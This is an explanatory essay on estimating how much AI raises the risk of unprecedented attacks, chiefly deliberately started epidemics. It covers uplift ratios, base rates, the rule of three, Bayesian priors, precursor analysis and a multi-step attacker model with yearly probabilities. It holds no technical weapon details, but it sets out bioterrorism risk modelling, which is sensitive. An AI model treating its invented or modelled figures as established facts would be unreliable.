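# Estimating how much AI raises the risk of attacks that have never happened

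## What is being estimated, and why the usual data are missing

Governments and AI developers want to know whether a new AI system makes a serious attack more likely. For common crimes, they can start from past cases, as an insurer does when estimating next year's burglary rate from the last few years. But no person or small group is known to have deliberately started a large epidemic, so there are no past cases from which to measure AI's effect. Other unprecedented attacks raise the same difficulty, but much of the research concerns biology, where a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

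Researchers therefore work with substitutes. They apply statistics to the fact that no such attack has happened, split an attack into steps, ask how past plots would have gone with AI help, grade attack plans that volunteers write, run controlled trials and collect forecasts. All of this work raises the same three questions: what can stand in for the missing data, how far anyone can trust the tests, and whether training improves the judgement that fills the remaining gaps, even when the probabilities are very small.

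### Uplift, in points and as a ratio

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with relying on the tools they would otherwise have. The baseline is their chance of success in a world that is the same except that the AI system does not exist.

The baseline usually includes the search engines, published papers and ordinary software that a determined person already has. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts only what a model adds to those. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise that lacked this comparison. Students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the organisers concluded that such models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. No group worked with the internet alone, so the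 exercise could not measure how much the chatbots added.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, also contrasts how different organisations use the word "uplift". The research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) applies the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human user involved. Although the word suggests an improvement, measured uplift can be zero or negative.

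There are two ways to express it, and they can give opposite impressions. Take an invented novice whose chance of completing some task is 1 in 100,000 without AI and 1 in 10,000 with it. The relative uplift is tenfold. The absolute uplift is 0.009 percentage points, from 0.001% to 0.01%, and if a thousand such novices tried, the expected number of successes would go from 0.01 to 0.1. Now take a specialist who goes from 40% to 60%. The ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is 20 points, and a thousand specialists would produce 200 extra successes. Anyone who heard only the ratios would rank the two cases the wrong way round. (A tiny difference can still matter. If each success killed 100,000 people, the thousand novices would account for 9,000 additional expected deaths.)

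Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio, U, which divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone. U = 1 means no effect. Because U has no units, it can be compared across tasks. When the baseline is zero, U becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This sign needs care in a small study, because the baseline can look like zero when it is not. If each of ten unaided participants has a 5% chance of success, all ten will fail about 60% of the time.

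The meaning of U also depends on which quantities are divided. In the published studies that Vaccaro and colleagues review, U ranges from 0.94 to 2.5, and most of these figures compare scores on written plans or other graded tasks. A plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead divides the expected yearly loss in dollars from each kind of cyberattack by its baseline. A "twofold uplift" could therefore mean double the score or double the expected loss.

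### From a test score to a yearly risk

Much of the confusion in public debate comes from mixing up four quantities: a model's test score, how much it helps a person, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the yearly risk to society.

A test score measures what a model does by itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. To benefit from such a model, a person has to ask the right questions, understand the answers and carry them out by hand. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report on a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices. Of those with access to AI models from the summer of 2025, 5.2% completed three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet,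 a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial shows that models can score well on tests without having a large effect on what users achieve, but AI has improved a good deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to how much current models would help novices.

Laboratory skill is in turn only part of a successful attack. Peppin and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that information usually matters early in a chain that also requires materials, equipment, practical skill and a release, and an attacker must complete it all without being caught. The yearly risk also depends on how many people try and how much harm a successful attack causes, both of which are unknown. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which produces a likelihood and a severity.

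To connect the four, analysts need a threat model, a description of who attacks, by what means, through which steps and to what effect. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a narrow one, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without outside direction, engineers a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It excludes state programmes and anthrax, which need separate estimates. Righetti asks what would follow if AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus and also helped attackers with planning. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, but the 90% ranges overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it.

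*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which covers a wider set of causes but sets a higher bar for harm. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if models reach several specified capabilities.

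| Quantity | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who completed three laboratory tasks (measured) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points | Parry and colleagues |
| Science graduates able to synthesise a virus (assumed) | about 1% | about 11% | 11 | 10 points | Righetti |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker (modelled) | 0.15% | 1.0% | about 7 | 0.85 points | Righetti |
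| Yearly chance of any human-caused epidemic (median expert forecast) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points | *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* |

In Righetti's model, AI raises graduates' success rate elevenfold but yearly risk only about sevenfold. One reason is that people with doctorates in laboratory biology already contribute to the baseline risk, and the model assumes that AI only doubles their success rate. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a smaller effect. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. The survey's definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with what a novice can learn from a chatbot.

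### What "no incidents" means

The historical record contains no completed case of the event in question, a deliberate release of a pathogen that spreads from person to person and kills thousands. It does include smaller attacks. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) ranks this among the largest bioterrorism incidents in American history. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Other groups tried to make biological weapons and failed.

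A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has occurred per year, per attempt or per person. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one, the anthrax letters, caused any deaths. The same list therefore gives a base rate of about one a year for incidents, one in 43 years for fatal incidents and zero for deliberate epidemics.

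A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past events that an analyst judges similar enough to the one in question. Even researchers counting roughly the same thing get very different rates. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019, about two every three years. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* gives 123 events with biological agents from 1990 through 2020, about four a year, which is six times the rate. The most common agent in the larger count is ricin, a plant poison that cannot pass from one person to another, so ricin cases seem to provide little evidence about the odds of an epidemic.

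When an attack has no close precedent, analysts borrow reference classes from other fields. To estimate how long a would-be attacker keeps trying before giving up, Righetti used evidence that included bomb plots and, as a rough check, data on how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Without such comparisons, analysts are usually left with a number that has no visible source.

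AI adds a problem that a longer or cleaner list would not solve, because a base rate is a guide to the future only while the process that produced it stays the same. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. If AI reduces that difficulty, it changes the process that kept the record empty. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2026 that many terrorists have long wanted such weapons and found them hard to get, and that AI could give unsophisticated actors more capability. He called this threat "not yet realised".

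Such a change would also not show up quickly in the record. Suppose that two groups attempt an attack each year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The probability of a decade without a successful attack is 98%. If AI raises each group's chance tenfold, to 1 in 100, that probability is still 82%. Having many incidents to study would not settle the matter either. Bengio and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, where reports of attacks are common, analysts can rarely tell whether a trend is due to AI or to something else.

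Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would answer the question directly. Bengio and colleagues add that a realistic study of weapons tasks could breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks instead, and governments classify much of the relevant data. The baseline is also hard to estimate, for which the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cites uncertain biological data, variation between settings and tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people acquire by practice and seldom write down.

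### Scoring a judgement

Neither records nor experiments are enough, so every such estimate depends partly on someone's judgement. Forecasting research offers ways to check whether a person's judgement is reliable, at least on questions whose answers eventually become known.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on about ten of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

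The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Averaging the score over many questions distinguishes good forecasters from lucky ones.

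A superforecaster is a generalist selected for accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Studies of AI risk tend to recruit superforecasters, who often have no special knowledge of the subject, alongside specialists. Righetti, for instance, asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review the epidemic model. Their median estimates went from 0.1% a year to 0.6%, somewhat below Righetti's own.

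Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, often with probabilities well away from zero. Scores are much less informative for rare events. Suppose one person gives an attack a 0.1% chance this year, another gives it 1%, and no attack occurs. Their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of zero, even though one forecast is ten times the other.

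## What can be inferred from a record with no events

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI. When a chemical plant has never had a particular kind of failure, an analyst still has to estimate its frequency, and colleagues sometimes suggest zero. *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011) adds a statistical tool to the twelve in an earlier summary. A few basic ones show how much we can infer from an empty record. This section uses the example of an attack that has not happened in 30 years of records.

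### The rule of three

Suppose that the attack has the same chance p of happening each year and that the years are independent. A single year passes quietly with probability 1 − p, and n years in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, thirty quiet years would be unsurprising, with a probability of 74%. If p were 50%, they would be close to impossible. An upper bound comes from finding the value of p at which the empty record is only just believable, which by convention means a probability of 5%:

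(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 30 years without an event, it gives an upper bound of 10% a year (the exact equation gives 9.5%), and lowering that bound to 0.15% would take 2,000 such years. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact number of event-free trials needed to bound a rate below 10% (29 trials), 1% (299) and 0.1% (2,995). It adds that "a bound is not a measurement". Thirty years without an event are evidence against a risk of 20% a year, but they are more likely if the risk is one in a million than if it is 1%.

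The bound also gets looser when an analyst watches for several kinds of attack at once, because there are more chances for one of the bounds to be wrong. The standard correction divides 0.05 by the number of kinds. With ten kinds and 30 years without an attack, this raises the bound for each kind from 10% to about 18%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) describes this correction and then develops a tighter method.

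### Turning a bound into an estimate

Many decisions require a best guess at p as well as an upper bound. Bayesian methods produce that guess by using the data to update a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was beforehand.

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the probability that the sun would rise tomorrow by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This assumption leads to the rule of succession, which estimates the probability of an event in the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n trials. The rule is equivalent to adding one event and one non-event to the record. After 30 years with no events, the estimate for the next year is 1/32, or 3.1%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event, which gives 0.5/31,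 or 1.6%.

| Method | What it adds to 0 events in 30 years | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Nothing | At most about 10% |
| Laplace | One event and one quiet year | 3.1% |
| Jeffreys | Half an event and half a quiet year | 1.6% |

The Laplace estimate is twice the Jeffreys estimate because its imaginary event is twice as large, and there are no real events to reduce the effect of that difference. With 30 events in 300 years, the Laplace estimate would be 10.3% and the Jeffreys estimate 10.1%. A single attack in year 31 would triple the Jeffreys estimate to 4.7%. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* gives an approximate 95% interval for that situation, which here runs from 0.3% to 15%.

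*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule typically overestimates the probability of unprecedented events, because it gives the event a 50% chance in the first period, before there are any data.

### Years, attempts or people

The estimate also depends on the unit of time. Suppose two analysts have the same 30 years without an attack and want the chance of at least one in the next 30. One treats the whole period as a single trial and gets 33% from Laplace's rule. The other applies the rule year by year and gets 49%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain this kind of disagreement by the priors implied by the units. Before seeing any data, the first analyst has assumed a 50% chance of an attack within 30 years, and the second has assumed 97%.

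Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that does not depend on how short the time intervals are. After T years without an event, the probability of no event in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T), which gives a 50% chance of an attack when t equals T, as it does here. But the formula still in effect adds an imaginary event to the record. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it will perform badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, conditions that fairly describe epidemic terrorism. The formula also does not determine when the record should begin. Starting 80 years ago gives a yearly risk of about 1.2%, while starting 20 years ago, on the grounds that the necessary technology was not available before then, gives about 4.8%.

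Counting people instead of years changes what the record implies about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people have had the skill to carry out the attack throughout the 30 years. That is 900,000 person-years without an attack, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 300,000 per skilled person per year. For all 30,000 people, the bound is 10% a year, the same as before. Now suppose AI gives the skill to 300,000 people who are otherwise like the first group. Counting only years would still give 10%, but counting people raises the bound to one expected attack a year, so the empty record no longer rules out anything of practical interest.

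The formulas assume that trials are independent, whatever the unit. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* uses the example of proofreading a book, and a reader's comment under the post points out that if the early pages were edited more than the later ones, finding no errors in them is a poor guide to the rest. Years without an attack have the same problem. If one technical obstacle stopped every group that tried, thirty years of failure are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

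### Informative priors, and the cost of caution

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that analysts who have a record with no events should put what they already know into the prior. Their first example is a new contrast agent, which is injected to make scans clearer. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. Hardly anyone would have thought that likely beforehand. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk falls to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%.

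This is more sensible than 1.8%, but the estimate falls to a seventh of its starting value on very little evidence. Even if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. The drop comes mostly from the shape of the prior. The distribution that fits those two judgements also gives more than a 50% chance that the new agent's risk is below one in 100 million, which few doctors would have intended. Researchers who use an informative prior therefore need to check what it implies beyond the numbers they used to build it.

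Their second example concerns Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. The chance that Casey had the disorder depends on the test's false-positive rate, but the record contained no false positives from which to estimate it. Using the rule-of-three upper bound, 3/13,000, looks cautious. Because the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, that bound puts the chance that Casey was ill at less than 2%. Using an informative prior, and the average estimate of the rate instead of the upper bound, raises the chance to 5.3%. The deliberately high estimate of the false-positive rate had produced a misleadingly low estimate of the risk the parents cared about, which was that Casey was ill.

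The same thing can happen with estimates of AI uplift. Suppose an AI system adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack. If the baseline is 0.15%, the risk rises nearly sevenfold. If the baseline is a "conservative" 10% taken from the rule of three, the risk rises by less than a tenth, and a reviewer might well dismiss the increase. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution candidly and leaving the caution to the decision-maker.

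### Near misses

Even if an event has never happened, something close to it may have. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, estimated the chance that one person's vote decides a US presidential election. Gelman (2005), in *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, explains that simple counting fails here because, with no ties in about 50 elections, Laplace's rule gives a 1/52 chance of a tie, which is not believable.

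"Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred: When Is Your Vote Decisive?" estimates the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability that the voter's state would otherwise be tied or one vote short of a tie, and the second is the probability that the state would then decide the national result. Both come from an election forecasting model fitted to earlier results, polls and economic data. For a close election such as that of 1992, the result is about 1 in 10 million, varying roughly tenfold between states.

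We can check the idea on other elections. Of 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 585 had margins below 1,000 votes, 49 below 100 and 6 below 10. The count shrinks roughly in proportion to the margin, so extending this pattern to a single vote gives about one decisive vote in 41,000 elections. This works because a tie is the extreme case of a close result. Gelman and colleagues trust their exact figures much less for landslide years, when a tie is far from anything in the data.

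The nuclear industry has the longest experience with such precursors. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has searched operating reports for events that could have been the start of a serious accident. It assigns each one a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*). The first study reviewed about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

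According to Sattison, this was possible because the law requires plants to report such events, resident inspectors would notice an omission, and engineers have models of how one failure leads to another. Attackers, by contrast, hide their failures, and governments classify many of the plots they uncover. A foiled plot is also much further from an epidemic than a 50-vote margin is from a tied election. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) ran into this lack of data in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they tried to derive common risk limits for AI companies. They could start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year for cybercrime, but they found the evidence for biology too thin to support any figure.

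### Similar systems and unseen kinds

*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes another option, borrowing data from similar equipment. Suppose a new pump has run for 30 years without failing, and pumps like it fail about once in 100 years. If individual pumps vary a lot, the group's history might count as only half a failure in 50 years, and the estimate for the new pump is 0.5/80, or 0.6% a year. If they are nearly identical, it might count as five failures in 500 years, and the estimate is 5/530, or 0.9%. A hierarchical model sets the group's weight from the observed variation between pumps. *Estimating treatment effects on rates of rare events using precursor data* (Gelman, 2019) suggests combining such models with precursors and informative priors when a treatment might change the rate of a rare outcome. AI access could be seen as such a treatment, but someone would still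 have to decide which attacks are similar enough to an engineered epidemic to be grouped with it.

Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking the Enigma cipher, estimates only the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a list of 40 incidents included four agents that appeared only once each, the chance that the next incident would involve an agent not on the list would be about 4/40, or 10%. When many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not yet appeared. But the method's reliability depends on the underlying distribution, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of this probability is reliable for every possible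 distribution.

The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) summarises a talk in which the engineer Alon Orlitsky described using this method on more than 50,000 terrorist incidents in some 12,000 cities. Its predictions for cities with few or no attacks in one year tracked the actual numbers in the next, but this depended on having thousands of cities to compare. Orlitsky argued that no such method can give the probability of a single yes-or-no event, such as a nuclear war next year. A first deliberate epidemic is also an event of this kind. In the invented list above, the 10% is the chance that the next agent will be new. It doesn't include the chance that the agent would spread.

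### Five quiet years as evidence about uplift

On the figures from Righetti's step-by-step model, five years without an attack are only weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the risk, though people sometimes argue that something would have happened by now if AI really helped attackers. The model puts the yearly risk at 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it. The probability of five years without an attack is therefore 0.9985^5, or 99.3%, if AI has made no difference, and 0.99^5, or 95.1%, if it has raised the risk to 1.0%. The ratio of the first probability to the second, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.04 and measures how strongly the quiet years favour "no effect". Someone who began with even odds that AI had raised the risk should now put the chance at 49%.

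Waiting longer helps very little. It would take about 81 years without an attack for the record to favour "no effect" by two to one, and about 270 for ten to one. A single attack would shift the odds much more, since it is 6.7 times as likely in a year with a 1.0% risk as in a year with a 0.15% risk.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same formula for safety tests in which evaluators give a model many prompts and count harmful answers. The rarer the harm, the weaker the evidence from a clean result, one with no harmful answers. With 520 prompts, a clean result barely distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But when the harm is common enough, a clean result is strong evidence. At rates of around 1%, a clean result on the same 520 prompts is more informative than a single harmful answer would be. The absence of epidemics is weak evidence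 because the yearly risk is low under both hypotheses and the record covers few years.

### When the risk is changing

All the simple formulas assume that p stays the same, but the worry is that AI will raise it. Suppose that the yearly risk is 0.15% for 25 years and that AI then raises it to 1.0% for five. The table shows the estimate each method would give if no attack occurred in those 30 years. It also includes an informative prior that is exactly right at the start, equivalent to one event in 667 years.

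| | After 25 quiet years | After 5 more, with AI | Using only the last 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| True yearly risk | 0.15% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Upper bound (exact) | 11.3% | 9.5% | 45% |
| Laplace estimate | 3.7% | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| Jeffreys estimate | 1.9% | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| Informative prior | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.15% |

The true risk rises almost sevenfold, while the bound and both default estimates fall. The estimate from the informative prior starts close to the true risk and does not change. Discarding the years before AI leaves only five years without an attack, which is so little evidence that the default estimates then mostly reflect the imaginary event.

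Precursors can reveal a change in risk sooner than accidents can, because there are more of them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators ordered many changes to American reactors. From the 58 precursors of 1980 and 1981, analysts estimated a core damage rate of 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. An accident-free record alone would have had to span more than 1,000 reactor-years to favour the lower rate over the earlier one by ten to one. However, the improvement was also estimated with a model, and Sattison cautions against inferring long-term trends from the programme's results, because its methods and selection rules kept changing.

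The equivalent for terrorism would be a count of serious plots, including failed ones. Suppose there has been one a year and AI would triple the number. If there were five plots in the next five years, the likelihood ratio would be about 90 to 1 against a tripling, compared with 1.04 from the absence of epidemics. The count would have to be nearly complete, since AI might also help plotters avoid detection. It also wouldn't show whether each plot had become more likely to succeed while the number of plots stayed the same.

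## Splitting an unprecedented attack into steps

An event that has never happened can consist of steps that have happened many times. In probabilistic risk analysis, engineers therefore split an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each from its own record, and multiply. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years (1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100). That is too rare to measure directly, but engineers could get every number in the calculation from maintenance logs. The assumption of independence is the weak point. If the second generator fails half the time when the first one does, perhaps because a flood reaches both, the answer becomes once in 2,000 years.

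Righetti applied this method to an epidemic started by a lone attacker. The yearly risks of 0.15% and 1.0% in the previous sections come from this model, which has six factors.

| Factor | Meaning | Evidence, as Righetti grades it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number with the relevant education and enough money | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in good conditions | Low |
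| Operational success | Share of those who could also overcome real-world obstacles, such as avoiding the police | Medium |
| Intent | Share of those who would try in a given year | Low |
| Escalation | Chance that a release causes more than 10,000 deaths | Low |
| Deaths | Number of deaths if it does | High |

Multiplying everything except deaths gives the yearly chance of an epidemic. Including deaths gives the expected yearly toll.

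### The multiplication

Righetti divides potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering ("science graduates") and everyone else. For science graduates without AI, the estimate starts with the roughly 20 million who can afford the equipment. If 1% of them could make the virus, that leaves 200,000 people. If a third of those could also overcome the real-world obstacles, that leaves 66,000. About 0.03 per million would try in a given year, which comes to 0.002 attacks a year, or one every 500 years. If an attack has a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, this group contributes a 0.04% chance of an epidemic each year.

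The table does the same for all three groups, using the rounded central values from the report's summary. Where AI changes a value, an arrow points to the new one.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
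| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

The total risk is about 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it. The 150,000 specialists account for about 70% of the risk without AI, but the science graduates account for more than 60% once AI is included.

The summary table in the original misleadingly describes the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". In the model, it is the share who succeed. Taking the label literally gives almost the same baseline, but 2.4% with AI instead of 1.4%.

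An experiment could support only part of this increase. A trial can measure whether AI enables more science graduates to make a virus, and the trial of 153 novices tested parts of that skill. If laboratory success among science graduates rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly chance rises from 0.17% to 0.57%. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of specialists and raises that of everyone else tenfold, which brings the yearly chance to 0.8%. Reaching 1.4% also requires assuming that twice as many non-specialists try because they can see that their chances have improved, which is plausible but can't be tested in a laboratory trial.

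### Why the simulation gives different numbers

Righetti's own results, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from a Monte Carlo simulation. It repeats the multiplication 100,000 times, each time drawing every factor at random from a range of plausible values. For the first result, 90% of the runs fell between 0.02% and 1.4%, and for the second, 90% fell between 0.15% and 12.75%.

Some of the difference from the hand calculation comes from the inputs. The report's detailed tables put operational success for the two larger groups at 26%, not 33%, and this change alone brings the totals to 0.16% and 1.1%.

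The rest comes from skewed ranges. For specialists, the central value for intent is 0.3 per million, in a range from 0.03 to 3. If those three values were equally likely, the median (the middle value) would be 0.3 but the average would be 1.1, because the highest value raises the average much more than the lowest reduces it. Multiplying several skewed factors makes the results even more skewed. The simulation's median result, its average result and the product of the central inputs are therefore three different numbers. Righetti's headline figures are medians.

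Anyone who needs a single probability for next year should use the average. If two equally credible models give risks of 0.1% and 1.9%, the chance of an epidemic is 1%. Righetti gave many of the inputs a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If the results have roughly that shape too, their ranges imply averages of about 0.4% without AI and 3% with it, more than twice the headline figures.

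The same problem affects the death toll. An epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people on average, so a yearly chance of 0.15% should mean 3,750 expected deaths a year. The report gives 2,000 because this figure is also a median. With AI, the median rises to 14,000.

### Where the inputs come from

The evidence is best for the first and last steps. To count people, Righetti starts from the roughly 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 science degrees awarded in the United States each year. He adds up the graduates of working age, removes those who could not afford the equipment, and multiplies by about four to cover the rest of the world. For deaths, there are centuries of data on natural pandemics, but the average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding pandemics that kill more than 100 million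 people reduces this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Laboratory success is much less certain. Some of the experts whom Righetti interviewed thought that even a specialist would struggle with a virus outside their own field, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. Several numbers come from the expert survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk*, and a small calculation shows how Righetti combined them with evidence about persistence. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles. Of those who work for at least a month, 32% continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The median survey respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Weighting each chance by the share of people who stop at that stage gives

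16% × 0.8% + 8% × 3.5% + 8% × 7% ≈ 1%

More than half of this total comes from the few who continue for a year. Righetti concludes that AI would have a large effect only if it sped novices up a great deal within three to six months, because most would otherwise have quit.

The estimate of intent rests almost entirely on judgement. Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with other rare violence, including assassination plots, mass shootings and pilots who deliberately crash their planes. The main text appears to overstate the rate of plots against American presidents, which it gives as 32 per 400 million person-years, or nearly 0.1 per million. There have been 32 plots since the Second World War, in an adult population that averaged about 175 million, which works out at one per 400 million person-years. The appendix has this lower figure, and its overall estimate of intent is one in a billion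 per person per year, but the model uses 30 in a billion for science graduates. With the appendix's estimate for everyone except the specialists, the yearly chance would be 0.12% without AI and about 0.3%, instead of 1.4%, with it.

The true rate could also be higher than the public record suggests. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack.

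To estimate the chance of escalation, Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that the outbreak then grows. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%, raising every result by a quarter. Outsiders cannot fully check these figures because they draw heavily on private conversations and the report omits some of the reasoning for security.

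### Borrowing a success rate from other crimes

No one has data on how often a person who can make a virus would also complete the steps of an attack that happen outside the laboratory. Righetti therefore uses success rates from other crimes and considers, for each one, whether the rate for an attack with a virus is likely to be higher or lower.

| Borrowed reference class | Success rate | Righetti's reading |
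|---|---|---|
| Plots against US presidents (2 of 32 injured the target) | 6% | Too low |
| Terrorist attacks that killed anyone, in the US and in Europe | 11% and 25% | Probably too low |
| Individuals who sought biological weapons (10 of 48 obtained them) | 21% | Roughly right |
| Four difficult tasks, each with a 30% failure rate | 24% | Roughly right |
| Terrorists interested in biological weapons, 20th century (8 of 14 acquired them) | 57% | Too high |
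| Lone attackers who did not reveal their specific plans | About 75% | Too high |
| Sophisticated heists (18 of 23) | 78% | Too high |

The 6% success rate for attacks on presidents is a reasonable lower bound, because presidents have far more protection than anything an epidemic attacker would face. The 78% rate for heists is a reasonable upper bound, because heist crews have more resources than a lone attacker and the ones in the study may not be typical. The record of people who sought biological weapons is the closest match, but it is biased in both directions. Failed attempts are easier to miss than successful ones, which makes the success rate look too high, while some of these people wanted substances that the authorities watch more closely than ordinary biological equipment, which makes it look too low. Righetti settles on about 20% for a typical novice.

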